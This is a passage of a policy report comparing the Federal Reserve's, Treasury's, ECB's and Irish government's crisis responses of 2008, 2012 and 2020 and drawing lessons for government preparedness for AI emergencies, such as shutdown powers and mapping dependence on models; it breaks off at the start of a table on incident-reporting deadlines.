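Over the next eight days the Fed announced new versions of four programmes from 2008, with some changes.

- **Commercial paper.** The New York Fed again lent to a company set up to buy the paper, as Engbith (2022) describes, but the Treasury now added $10 billion from its Exchange Stabilization Fund, according to Liberty Street Economics (2020), the New York Fed's blog. The main worry in 2008 had been paper backed by pools of assets, whereas in 2020 it was ordinary companies' ability to fund their operations, as *The Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2022) explains.
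- **Primary dealers.** These are the securities firms that trade directly with the New York Fed. In 2008 they could borrow only overnight, Yang (2018), in *Primary Dealer Credit Facility*, notes, and in 2020 for up to 90 days. The Fed had widened the range of acceptable collateral after Lehman failed, according to Martin and McLaughlin (2022), in *The Primary Dealer Credit Facility*. In 2020 it accepted a broad range, including shares, from the start.
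- **Money market funds.** The Fed lends to banks that buy assets from these funds. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, lists three changes: banks could buy more kinds of asset, the Treasury covered some of the risk, and regulators did not make banks hold capital against what they bought.
- **Asset-backed securities.** The Fed lends to investors who buy bonds backed by car loans, credit card debt and the like. The Treasury's protection against losses came from TARP the first time and from the Exchange Stabilization Fund the second.

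The Fed never restarted its well-known auctions of loans to banks, which it had begun in 2007 partly to lessen the stigma of borrowing. Staff argued that ordinary Fed loans were now cheaper than in 2007, that the law would force the Fed to disclose both kinds of borrowing anyway, and that foreign banks had been the main users of the auctions. Kashkari said he had hoped for better arguments. Randal Quarles, a Fed governor, put the odds that ordinary loans would be enough at no better than 60–40.

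### How much time reuse saved

The table's starting date is the Fed's loan to Bear Stearns on 14 March 2008 for the dealer programme, Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 for the other three programmes that year, and 13 March 2020 for all four programmes in 2020. "First use" is the day the Fed first provided money through the programme.

| Programme | Crisis | Announced | Days from shock to announcement | First use | Days from announcement to first use |
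|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary dealers | 2008 | 16 March | 2 | 17 March | 1 |
| | 2020 | 17 March | 4 | 20 March | 3 |
| Money market funds | 2008 | 19 September | 4 | 22 September | 3 |
| | 2020 | 18 March | 5 | 23 March | 5 |
| Commercial paper | 2008 | 7 October | 22 | 27 October | 20 |
| | 2020 | 17 March | 4 | 14 April | 28 |
| Asset-backed securities | 2008 | 25 November | 71 | 25 March 2009 | 120 |
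| | 2020 | 23 March | 10 | 25 June | 94 |

Having a model to copy sharply cut the time to announcement for the two programmes that had taken longest to devise. It helped much less with the time to first use, and three of the four programmes took longer to open in 2020 than in 2008. The starting dates are debatable, because the market for mortgage-backed paper had been in trouble since August 2007, and counting from then would make all the 2008 times far longer. The Fed may also have been in less of a hurry in 2020 once its announcements had calmed investors.

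The Fed announced its emergency lending facilities quickly in 2020 because it had settled most of the hard questions beforehand. It had a legal basis in Section 13(3), a tested design and people who had worked on the 2008 facilities. Its lawyers could work from the 2008 contracts. The Treasury secretary, whose approval the Fed now needed, gave it without delay.

How soon a programme opened depended more on who would use it than on whether it had been tried before. There were 24 primary dealers in March 2020, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Reintroduces Primary Dealer Credit Facility in Crisis Effort*. The New York Fed dealt with them all the time, which is why the first dealer programme, though untried, could open a day after the Fed announced it. Companies that wanted to sell commercial paper to the Fed had to register, and the New York Fed did not open registration until 6 April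 (Structured Finance Association, 2020), almost three weeks after the announcement.

Two new programmes support this. On 23 March the Fed also announced that it would buy corporate bonds and would soon set up the Main Street programme for small and medium-sized businesses. BloombergQuint's *Fed Bought Time With Emergency Cut While Eyeing New Programs* distinguishes these from the programmes the Fed revived from 2008. The bond purchases began on 12 May, 50 days after the announcement, with shares in bond funds. Main Street was not ready to buy loans until 6 July, 105 days after the announcement. So a new programme that bought from an organised market opened well before the revived one for asset-backed securities, and the slowest was Main Street, which had to reach thousands of firms the Fed had never dealt with.

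Kashkari had anticipated this on 15 March. He said the government knew how to bail out airlines and car makers, but he could not say what would work for thousands of restaurants, barbershops and coffee shops. He compared it to 2008, when people asked why the Treasury didn't rescue millions of homeowners one by one, and the Treasury had no idea how to do that in a reasonable time.

An AI emergency could involve either kind of recipient. Few companies train the most capable models, so a government could agree contacts and procedures with them beforehand, as the New York Fed does with its dealers. People who have copied a model's weights are more like the coffee shops, but they may not want to be found.

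### How much to fix in advance

A government that waits for a crisis before it asks for powers has to frighten people to get them. In September 2008 Paulson and Bernanke gave Congress, first in private and then in public hearings, the warning that Swagel had foreseen in the spring. The S&P 500 fell almost 9% on the day the House voted down the TARP bill. Swagel believes the way TARP came about must have contributed to the sudden halt in spending by households and firms that autumn, although he thinks the halt would probably have happened without it, and perhaps sooner.

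The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the summer of 2008 shows the value of granting authority in advance. On 30 July Congress gave their regulator the power to take them over without further approval from Congress. The regulator used this power on 7 September, sooner than anyone had expected. If the Treasury had needed another vote, it would have been asking for one in the week before Lehman failed. But Congress acted only after both companies were visibly in trouble, so the authority was in place only weeks before it was needed.

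The usual objection to fixing tools in advance is that they fit the last crisis. The commercial paper programme is a good test, because Lehnert pointed out this mismatch two days before the Fed announced it. A facility that started automatically when a preset condition was met might have opened on 13 March with the rules of 2008 and shut out the companies under most pressure. But the Fed deliberated for four days and at first still accepted only top-rated paper, as Treasury & Risk's *Fed Unleashes Emergency Loan Facilities* (2020) reported, so on that point at least the delay brought no improvement. The Fed lost more time in the four weeks of setup that followed, which it could have shortened by keeping the buying company in existence and the likely sellers registered.

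TARP is the better argument for discretion. If Congress had passed a law in April 2008 that allowed only asset purchases, the Treasury would have had a fund in September but could not have used it for the capital injections that banks needed in October.

A rescue that everybody knows about in advance also invites moral hazard. Logan told the committee on 15 March 2020 that many investors already expected the commercial paper programme and the loan auctions. Keeping plans vague does not prevent this problem, because investors learn from past rescues. Bear Stearns's lenders avoided a loss in March 2008 even though no standing rule protected them, and Swagel writes that foreign investors were not prepared for Lehman to fail six months later.

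Rules made in advance can at least attach fees or conditions to government help. Managers of money market funds liked the Treasury's guarantee in September 2008 until they learned that they would have to pay for it. Rosengren wanted banks to stop buying back shares before the Fed did more for them in 2020. He remembered that regulators had let banks keep paying out money during the previous crisis, and that the government then had to recapitalise them with TARP funds. It is easier to get firms to accept such conditions before they are in danger and before the government is too frightened to insist.

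Both crises support giving officials broad legal powers early and preparing the practical details thoroughly, while letting officials decide when and for whom to use the powers. Moral hazard is a weaker objection to standing powers over AI, such as the power to order a shutdown, than to bank rescues. A bank that expects a rescue has a reason to take risks, whereas a company gains nothing from being shut down. The prospect of a shutdown order may instead give an AI company a reason to keep quiet about what its systems are doing.

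## Why a large enough promise can stop a panic

A government that guarantees a bank's debts may never have to pay anything, because a bank whose depositors trust the guarantee can pay its debts itself. Governments and central banks have made several very large promises of this kind since 2008. Some cost nothing, while Ireland's helped push the country into an international bailout.

### What a guarantee changes

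Consider again the bank with 100 depositors of $1 each, whose loans will bring in $110 at maturity but only $70 today. Suppose the government promises to cover any shortfall, so that every depositor gets at least $1 whether they withdraw today or wait. A depositor who waits then gets $1 if the others run and about $1.05 if they don't. Waiting is never worse than withdrawing, so only the 10 people who need cash today withdraw, and the government pays nothing. If everyone had run anyway, it would have paid $30. Diamond and Dybvig point out that it would not matter if the tax behind such a guarantee were very damaging, because the government never has to levy it.

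A smaller promise can cost the government more than a larger one. If the government can put up only $10, the tipping point rises from about 17 withdrawals to 35, which helps against a mild scare. But a depositor who expects everyone else to run still does better by joining them, so a run can still happen, and the government then loses its $10.

The example makes three generous assumptions. The first is that the loans are good, so only beliefs drive the panic. If the loans would pay just $90 at maturity, the guarantee would cost about $13 even if only 10 people withdrew. The second is that the promise covers everyone who can run. If it covered only half the depositors, the other 50 might run, and the bank would have to sell so many loans to pay them that the government would owe nearly $19 to the depositors it covered. The third is that nobody doubts the government can find the $30. If depositors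 doubted it, the $30 promise would be no better than the $10 one.

Diamond says it is important to convince all depositors that a run will stop and to make sure they all know that the others are convinced. That favours announcing the promise publicly and in simple terms. It also favours a binding commitment over a central bank's discretion to lend, since depositors may run just because they doubt that the central bank is willing to lend. Diamond and Dybvig cite the 1930s, when the Fed had the power to lend to banks but lent little.

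The table compares five promises with what they cost.

| Promise | Announced size | Amount paid or bought |
|---|---|---|
| US backing for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, July 2008 | No stated limit | About $190 billion |
| US guarantee of money market funds, September 2008 | $3.2 trillion of savings, with $50 billion behind it | No claims |
| Irish bank guarantee, September 2008 | About €440 billion | About €64 billion |
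| European Central Bank bond buying, September 2012 | No limit | Nothing |
| Fed corporate bond programmes, March 2020 | $750 billion after an expansion in April | About $14 billion |

### Money market funds in September 2008

A money market fund aims to keep its shares worth exactly $1. The Reserve Primary Fund had put 1.2% of its assets into Lehman's debt, and on 16 September 2008 its shares fell to 97 cents. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009), within two days investors took $169 billion out of funds that lent to companies and moved $89 billion into funds that held government debt. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* (2014) notes that the run also hit funds whose assets were sound. So this panic came close to the one in the example,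 in which fear causes most of the damage.

On 19 September the Treasury announced it would guarantee the funds. According to the panel, withdrawals from the riskier funds stopped that day, though it quotes an industry report saying they slowed over the next few days. Either way, investors calmed down before the guarantee had been worked out in detail. The programme did not open until 29 September, and funds had until 8 October to sign up.

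*Treasury Announces Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (U.S. Treasury, 2008) set out the terms of the guarantee. A fund paid 0.01% or 0.015% of its assets for the first three months, depending on how close its shares were to $1. Funds whose shares were below 99.5 cents could not join. The guarantee covered only money that investors had in a fund on 19 September. Otherwise savers might have moved their deposits out of banks to get the new protection, causing a run on the banks. Banks complained about the competition anyway, which helped persuade Congress to raise the limit on deposit insurance.

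Steven Shafran, who led the work at the Treasury, called the design "death insurance", according to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of the programme. A fund could claim only if it closed down and sold its assets, so its parent company had a strong reason to cover small losses itself. The programme protected 93% of the industry's assets at its height. When it ended a year later, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009) reported no losses and about $1.2 billion in fees. The government had originally expected to lose $2.5 billion.

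The guarantee did not achieve this alone. The Fed's loans to banks that bought assets from the funds reached $152 billion by 1 October. Parent companies kept supporting their funds. In January 2009 the Treasury bought $3.6 billion of securities from another fund in the Reserve group, apparently to prevent a claim under the guarantee. The New Bagehot Project reports that scholars still disagree about how much of the recovery was due to the guarantee. The guarantee was probably necessary, because the Fed's loans helped funds meet withdrawals but did not assure investors that they would get a full dollar back.

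#### Could the Treasury have paid?

The $50 billion behind the guarantee was less than 2% of the money it covered. If every fund had lost 3 cents on the dollar, as the Reserve Primary Fund did, the bill would have been around $96 billion. The Treasury reasoned that the problem was a shortage of cash and that actual losses would be small. Many of the funds also held US government debt, which was already safe. But the guarantee probably worked because investors assumed that the United States would find more money if the $50 billion ran out. The panel complained that the Treasury never made clear how far it intended to honour the promise.

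The legal basis was weak too. The money came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The Gold Reserve Act of 1934 lets the Treasury use this fund, with the president's approval, to deal in gold, foreign currency and "other instruments of credit and securities" in ways consistent with US obligations to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Treasury had mostly used the fund to support the dollar and lend to foreign governments. It argued that stopping the run served international stability because the run was straining markets around the world. The panel thought almost any domestic programme could pass such a test. It asked for the Treasury's formal legal analysis and did not get it.

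Congress also objected, and on 3 October, in the law that created TARP, it barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any such guarantee again. Yet investors seem to have believed the promise despite its doubtful legal basis and thin reserve. They may have cared more about whether the government would pay than about its legal authority to do so.

### The European Central Bank in 2012

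Four years later, investors were pulling their money out of the bonds of several euro-area governments. Yields on Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government bonds rose from around 2% in 2009 to between 7% and 20% in 2011, according to the NBER's *Quantifying the Impact of ECB Policies during the Debt Crisis*. A government that has to refinance its debt at such rates may be unable to pay, even if it could easily have paid at 2%. By 2012 investors also feared that a country might leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency. Cœuré's *Outright Monetary Transactions, one year on* (2013) describes this as a "bad equilibrium", in which the fear of an exit raises borrowing costs until the country has to leave.

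In July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September, the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set out what that meant. The ECB would buy government bonds with one to three years left to run. It set no limit on the amount, a promise it could keep because it creates euros. Before the ECB would buy its bonds, a country had to accept a programme of economic reforms from the euro area's rescue fund.

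The ECB also said it would rank equally with other lenders if a government defaulted. This mattered because investors in Greek bonds had taken heavy losses earlier that year while the ECB took none. If the ECB were repaid first, each bond it bought would make the other bondholders' claims riskier.

The ECB never bought a bond under the programme. A year later, the extra interest that Italy and Spain paid over Germany on ten-year debt had fallen back to its summer 2011 level, and deposits at banks in the stressed countries had risen by about €210 billion. By contrast, an earlier ECB programme had bought more than €200 billion of government bonds without ending the crisis.

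Cœuré's explanation should be treated with some caution because he sat on the ECB's board and was defending its policy. In *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen tried to divide the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese yields by cause. Lower fear of default accounted for 37%, and lower fear of leaving the euro for only 13%. The other half came from an easing of what they call market segmentation, a shortage of investors willing or able to hold the bonds. Their figures combine the earlier purchases with the later promise, so they don't show the effect of the promise alone. But they suggest that the ECB's policies eased other pressures on yields besides the fear of a break-up, which was the ECB's stated target.

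### Corporate bonds in March 2020

The Fed announced corporate bond programmes on 23 March 2020 and expanded them to $750 billion on 9 April, with $75 billion from the Treasury to absorb losses. When it first announced them, large companies with good credit ratings were paying about 4 percentage points more than the US government to borrow. That spread had roughly halved by the time the Fed made its first purchase on 12 May. The Fed eventually bought about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds, less than 2% of the announced capacity.

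The Fed took many other steps on 23 March, and Congress was about to pass a huge spending bill. Three groups of economists tried to separate the effect of the corporate bond promise from the effects of everything else.

*When Selling Becomes Viral* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2021) compared bonds with credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a company defaults. Bonds of safe companies had become much cheaper than the price of this insurance implied. This suggests that their owners were selling whatever they could to raise cash, because if they had sold in expectation of more defaults, the price of the insurance should have risen to match. The gap closed after the Fed's announcements. Good news about the economy cannot easily explain this, since it would have moved both prices. The Fed's other measures are harder to rule out, because they also supplied investors with cash.

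*The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk* (Gilchrist, Wei, Yue and Zakrajšek, 2020) uses the rule that the Fed would buy only bonds with five years or less to run to measure the effect of its promise. It estimates, from a comparison of bonds near the limits of eligibility, that the announcements cut spreads on eligible bonds by 0.7 percentage points. Comparing eligible and ineligible bonds of the same companies gives a difference of 0.2 points. The second comparison removes anything that affects a company as a whole, but it probably understates the promise's effect, since a company that can sell its short bonds is also less likely to default on its long ones. The Fed's purchases lowered spreads by only another 0.05 points.

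*It's What You Say and What You Buy* (Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar, 2020) is more favourable to the purchases. It tracks prices and trading conditions through each stage of the programmes and compares bonds that the Fed could and could not buy. About a third of the improvement came on the day of the first announcement, and more came as the Fed published details and started buying. So the promise produced much of the improvement, but investors seem to have wanted some evidence that the Fed would keep it, which the Fed provided by buying only $14 billion of bonds.

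### Two promises that governments had to keep

#### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In July 2008 Paulson asked Congress for the power to lend to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and buy their shares, with no stated limit. The two companies owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of US mortgages. He told senators that if people know you have a bazooka, you may not have to take it out. Congress agreed, but within six weeks the government had to take over both companies.

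The promise failed mainly because the losses were real. The companies together had about $84 billion of capital in the middle of 2008 and reported losses of about $109 billion for the year. Some of those losses came from accounting write-downs that they later reversed, so how insolvent they were is debatable. But investors had good reason to expect house prices to fall further, and the promise could not change that.

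The promise also didn't protect buyers of new shares, whose money the companies needed. Lenders could expect the government to protect them, but new shareholders risked losing everything if Paulson used his power. Private investors stayed away, which made it more likely that he would have to use it. The Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion, though the companies later paid it more than that in dividends.

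#### Ireland

On the night of 29 September 2008, as Irish banks were running out of cash, the government decided to guarantee almost all the debts of six of them for two years. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice what the country produced in a year. It worked at first, and money flowed into Irish banks, which annoyed other governments.

The Irish banks had lent heavily to property developers, and many of the loans were bad, but officials believed that the banks were solvent and only short of cash. The government put about €64 billion into the banks, roughly two-fifths of a year's output, and more than half of it went to Anglo Irish Bank and the smaller Irish Nationwide. In 2010 the government's deficit reached about 32% of output, mostly because of the banks. That November Ireland had to accept an €85 billion rescue programme from the European Union and the IMF. Public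 debt rose from about 25% of output in 2007 to about 120% in 2012, although the recession and the loss of property taxes caused more of the increase than the banks did.

The Irish state was also too small for its promise. *A Pyrrhic Victory?* (Acharya, Drechsler and Schnabl, 2014) shows how the danger moved from the banks to the government. After the promise, the annual cost of insuring the Irish banks' debt fell overnight from about 4% to 1.5%. Within six months, the cost of insuring the government's own debt had risen to about 4%. By comparison, the US guarantee of money market funds covered about a fifth of a year's output. The United States also borrows in a currency its own central bank issues, while Ireland borrowed in euros, which it could not create.

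The guarantee was also too broad. To stop a run, a guarantee has to cover all the funding that can be withdrawn in a panic, but nothing more. Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank in 2009, argued in *The Irish Banking Crisis* (2010) that the government had to give some guarantee but did not need to include existing long-term bonds. Their owners could not withdraw before the bonds matured, so covering them did nothing to stop the run and only moved losses from investors to taxpayers.

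The two-year limit caused another problem. The banks borrowed heavily for periods that ended before the guarantee did, so a large share of their debt came due in September 2010, when confidence in the government was already failing.

A government that promised spare capacity after the loss of an AI service would face the same difficulty as Ireland. If the failed service had handled 40% of all use, the others would need two-thirds more capacity to take on its users, and nobody can create computing capacity overnight the way a central bank creates money. The promise would be credible only if the government had already reserved the capacity or was ready to ration it. Whether any promise could affect the behaviour of an AI system itself is a separate question.

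### The expectation of the next rescue

A promise that costs nothing when it is made may still be expensive later because of moral hazard. The Chicago Booth Review's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains that a bank with insured depositors knows a risky investment won't cause a run. Diamond and Dybvig add that banks which expect rescue only in a general crisis have a reason to take the same risks, so that they fail together. Their example was the risk of a rise in interest rates. Such a rise brought down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, and the government then protected even its uninsured depositors.

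*Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2025) measures this expectation for the Fed's bond programmes. It uses the prices of options, which pay out only if markets move by a certain amount, to estimate how much help investors expected in each possible future. Investors thought that if conditions got worse, the Fed would support prices five times as much as in the middling case. Much of what calmed them was therefore a promise that the Fed had never spelled out. The paper also finds that such expectations go on distorting prices long after the announcement, so the $14 billion that the Fed spent is a poor measure of what the programmes cost.

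Bernanke and colleagues accept that rescues encourage risk-taking, and they think it is a mistake to respond too quickly to ordinary failures. But when a crisis threatens the whole system, they say, the harm from future recklessness is small compared with the harm from a collapse. That is a good argument for making the promise once a panic has started, but it leaves open how much officials should do beforehand to make the promise less attractive to those who might rely on it.

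The most successful designs protected the people who could run and penalised those who had taken the risks. Money market investors would have got their dollar back, but the manager would have lost the fund. Holders of Spanish bonds would have had a buyer, but Spain's government would have had to give up some control over its economic policy. Cœuré argued that the political consequences were enough to stop governments from relying on the ECB. But investors will not put new money into a firm if they expect the rescue to wipe them out, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac showed.

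Congress tried to deal with the problem by forbidding another rescue. On 13 March 2020 Massad, a former Treasury official who had overseen TARP, urged Congress in *Coronavirus pandemic* (2020) to restore the guarantee powers it had limited after 2008. Two weeks later Congress suspended, until the end of the year, its ban on guaranteeing money market funds, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*. The Treasury did not use the power, but investors could see that the ban had lasted only until the next crisis. That makes the ban, which is now back in force, hard to believe.

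## Not knowing who is exposed to whom

Unless lenders trust a government to cover every loss, they need to know which banks are in trouble. If they can't tell, their safest course is to withdraw their money from every bank, including the sound ones. In September 2008, neither lenders nor officials could tell who would lose money if Lehman or AIG failed.

### How ignorance spreads a panic

*Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) explains how a modest loss at one bank can freeze lending by all of them. The banks in the model form a circle, and each has lent to one neighbour and borrowed from the other. A bank knows who owes it money, but not who owes money to that debtor.

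Suppose ten banks, A to J, have lent to each other in a circle. B has lent $200 to A, C has lent $200 to B, and so on round to A, which has lent $200 to J. Each bank also has $40 in cash and $60 of other assets, which would fetch only $30 if no other bank wanted to buy them. A then unexpectedly has to pay $180 to somebody outside the circle, who must be paid before B.

If every bank can see the whole circle, the damage stops at B. A raises $100 from its cash and assets but is still $80 short, so it repays B only $120. B covers the missing $80 from its own cash and assets and repays C in full. The other eight banks know they are safe, so they pay full price for what A and B are selling and still have $200 to lend to households and companies.

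Now suppose each bank can see only its own debtor. Eight banks know they have not lent to A, but any of them might have lent to the bank that did. If assets still sell at full price, this uncertainty does not matter, because B can absorb the loss. At half price, A raises only $70 and leaves B short by $110. B can also raise only $70, so C loses $40. Each of the eight banks fears that it is in C's position, so it sells its assets and hoards the cash. With no banks left to buy, the price does fall by half. B now fails as well as A, and new lending drops from $200 to nothing, although seven banks were never in danger.

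As in a bank run, either outcome can happen if the banks expect it. If A has to pay more than $200, only the bad outcome is possible, because C would then lose money even at full prices. A small increase in the initial loss can therefore freeze the whole system.

In the model, each bank prepares for the worst position it could be in. That assumption is extreme, but Caballero and Simsek say ordinary dislike of risk would be enough. The shock also has to be one that banks did not foresee or could not easily insure against. A chain of two bank failures is enough, because the harm comes from banks that fear they might be next. The model therefore avoids an objection to older theories of contagion, which was that long chains of failures are implausible.

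A rescue of A could leave every bank better off even if they all paid for it, but no bank has enough reason to contribute on its own. A map of the circle would also help, since it would turn the second case back into the first, but officials had no such map in 2008.

### Lehman's contracts and AIG's two businesses

Lehman was a large dealer in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's ability to pay its debts. Investment banks published the number and total value of these contracts but not their terms or the counterparties (the firms on the other side). So nobody outside could tell who would be owed how much if Lehman failed, according to *September 2008*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

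The New York Fed had monitored Lehman on site every day since March, but its monitors focused on whether the firm had enough cash. Emails in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010) show officials trying to learn more in August without alarming anyone. Patrick Parkinson, a senior Fed economist, wanted to gather information on Lehman's derivatives and to form a group of executives from large firms to prepare for a big default. Steven Shafran at the Treasury replied that asking executives to join the group could itself signal trouble. When New York Fed staff met Lehman to ask about derivatives, the meeting "caused a stir", and they had to assure the firm that their questions were not about Lehman in particular.

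New York Fed officials were also very reluctant to ask for copies of Lehman's master agreements, each of which sets the general terms for trades between two parties, because they feared that the request would send a "huge negative signal". According to *Lehman and "Orderly Liquidation"* (2012), Lehman's US estate reported 930,000 derivatives trades under 6,120 master agreements. Officials could have learned from the agreements whom to worry about, though not how much anyone was owed.

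By 5 September the Fed had decided to ask Lehman for the data. On 9 September New York Fed staff circulated a list showing more than 1.3 million derivatives deals, and on 15 September Lehman filed for bankruptcy. The number of contracts is still uncertain. Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* puts it at more than 900,000. The counts may differ because they cover different parts of the group, which had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries. Lehman's large counterparties needed several years just to terminate their contracts. Lehman's managers had avoided planning for bankruptcy, partly because they thought that planning for it would bring it about.

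The officials' caution was reasonable, but asking for the data risked causing alarm only because they had waited until Lehman was in trouble. A regulator that collects the same data from every firm every month can ask for it without revealing concern about any particular firm.

Two of AIG's businesses put it in danger. Its life insurance companies lent out securities in return for cash and invested much of that cash in mortgage securities, which left AIG short of cash when the borrowers wanted their money back. Another part of AIG sold credit protection, promising to cover losses on mortgage-related securities, and had to hand over collateral as those securities lost value. McDonald and Paulson (2015) calculate in *AIG in Hindsight* that AIG lost at least $21 billion on the first business and more than $30 billion on the second.

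Officials knew some of this. On 14 August a New York Fed analyst warned that AIG was under growing pressure, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that his concerns included securities lending and demands for collateral. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was generally comfortable with the company's cash position. On 2 September, two weeks before the Fed had to rescue AIG, a New York Fed paper called that position "precarious" but said AIG probably did not need access to Fed loans to survive.

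AIG's trading partners turned out to be in less direct danger than its losses suggest. By 16 September, AIG had lost about $34 billion on its main portfolio of credit protection but had already handed over $22.4 billion in collateral. Its largest trading partners each had less than a tenth of their equity capital at risk. Lenders who knew this would have had less reason to fear the banks that traded with AIG, though AIG's bankruptcy could still have done great damage in other ways. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later suggested that officials could ease the time pressure of such a rescue by compiling the information they need in advance.

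### The stress tests of 2009

In early 2009, investors still doubted the big banks after the government had put capital into them. Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, said investors expected heavy losses but were unusually unsure how heavy. The Treasury and bank regulators responded to these doubts on 10 February by announcing stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a bad recession. The tests covered the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of US banking system assets.

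Each bank estimated its losses and earnings for 2009 and 2010 under the consensus forecast and under a harsher one, in which house prices fell another 22% in 2009. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks checking the estimates. Because every bank had worked from the same assumptions, the reviewers could compare similar loans across banks and challenge optimistic estimates.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) published the results for each bank on 7 May, breaking with the usual practice of keeping bank examinations secret. In the test's harsher scenario, the 19 banks tested would lose $599 billion over two years. Their loan losses would reach 9.1%, a higher rate than US banks had suffered in any two years since 1920. Ten banks needed another $185 billion of capital between them. They had already covered $110 billion of this through steps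 such as selling businesses and through better earnings than the test assumed, which left $75 billion to find.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) measured how investors reacted to four announcements by comparing each bank's share returns around those dates with the returns predicted from how its shares had previously moved with other financial shares. The table gives the average difference for the 18 banks with traded shares.

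| Three trading days in 2009 | News | Nine banks that needed capital | Nine banks that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 February | Tests announced | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| 23–25 February | Terms of public capital; Bernanke plays down nationalisation | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| 23–27 April | Method published | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| 6–8 May | Results published | +12.8% | +3.1% |

The two groups moved so differently in February that investors must already have had a good idea which banks were short of capital. Investors still learned something from the results, because the total shortfall of $75 billion was below the $100–200 billion that analysts expected. Peristiani and colleagues also find that banks with unexpectedly large gaps did worse in May. This finding is less secure, because it rests on 18 banks and uses each bank's February share price jump as a proxy for the gap investors expected. Without that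 adjustment, the relationship disappears.

### Why publication needed public capital

By far the largest reaction came over three days in late February, before the examiners had any results. The Treasury explained how it would supply capital to banks that could not raise it privately, and Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise a bank when it "just isn't necessary". Peristiani and colleagues cannot fully separate the effects of the two announcements. But the cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt also fell, which suggests that lenders were relieved that nationalisation looked less likely, and that the reaction did not come only from shareholders who liked the Treasury's terms.

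The ten-bank example shows why it mattered that the Treasury committed capital before the results were published. If a regulator publishes who owes whom in the circle and nobody will supply the $80 that A is short, the eight banks beyond B can stop worrying, but anyone who can withdraw from A will do so at once. In 2009, ten of the 19 banks turned out to be short of capital. Publishing their names without a way to fill the gaps would have given lenders a list of banks to avoid. The Treasury's commitment, which GAO describes as part of TARP, made it safe to name them. The Treasury closed the new capital programme that November without investing anything through it, although it gave one of those ten banks, the car lender GMAC, more money through another programme.

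Public capital also makes it easier for supervisors to test banks honestly, because a supervisor with no money to cover a shortfall has a reason not to look for one. In July 2010 European supervisors reported that only seven of the 91 banks they had tested were short of capital. Ireland's two largest banks passed, four months before the country needed an international rescue.

### Better records and a remaining blind spot

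After 2008, the G20 group of large economies agreed that firms should report derivatives trades to central databases. It also backed the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company the same way everywhere. With the trade reports and the codes, a regulator can in principle add up what hundreds of subsidiaries owe one another, which nobody could do for Lehman.

The records are still incomplete, and they sit in separate databases that no single regulator can see in full. In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and its banks lost more than $10 billion. Each bank knew about its own trades with Archegos but not the size of the firm's positions at other banks. US rules for reporting the type of swap Archegos used took effect only that November, 11 years after Congress had called for them.

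### What a government could learn within a day

In an AI emergency, officials would want to know which models are running where, who holds their weights, and which services depend on them.

Governments could find out most about models that customers can use only through the developer's own service. The developer and a few cloud companies know which machines run the model and which accounts use it, so a government with the right contacts could learn the basics by telephone. Developers must notify the European Commission of their most capable models, which tells the EU the models' names but not where they run. But the developer may not know what its models are doing, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

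The same few companies should be able to say who holds the weights of such a model, unless somebody has stolen them. Once a developer publishes weights, nobody can list all the copies. A website may count downloads, but it can't count the copies people pass on elsewhere.

Dependence on a model is harder to trace, and here the circle of banks is a close parallel. A hospital knows who supplies its software, but may not know which model the supplier uses or whose computers run it. If a government shut down that model, hospitals that did not depend on it might join the rush to other suppliers as a precaution. Finance is ahead of other sectors in tracking such dependence. Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. Authorities can use these registers to find shared suppliers.

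Little research has tested what governments could do with such information in time. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and, in a pilot, rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. They judged that governments could not use most of the 13 in time without specific preparation, especially those that involve AI companies' own infrastructure. They assigned the ratings themselves and call the pilot underpowered, so it is more useful for deciding which questions to ask than for judging how prepared any government is.

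Developers publish test results for many of their most advanced models. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to US senators with other organisations in September, therefore overstates the problem when it says that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what such models can do. But the results cover only a model's abilities, and a hospital cannot use them to find out whether it depends on the model.

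A government with a full map of who is exposed to whom should not always publish it. Naming the services that rely on a flawed model before anyone can fix it would show attackers where to strike, much as naming weak banks before there was capital to support them would have invited runs. A register of who holds valuable model weights would also attract thieves. Officials could collect the information routinely, keep it secure, and tell affected services first.

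### How quickly companies must report an incident

Three laws set deadlines for developers of the most capable models, though New York's was not yet in force in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
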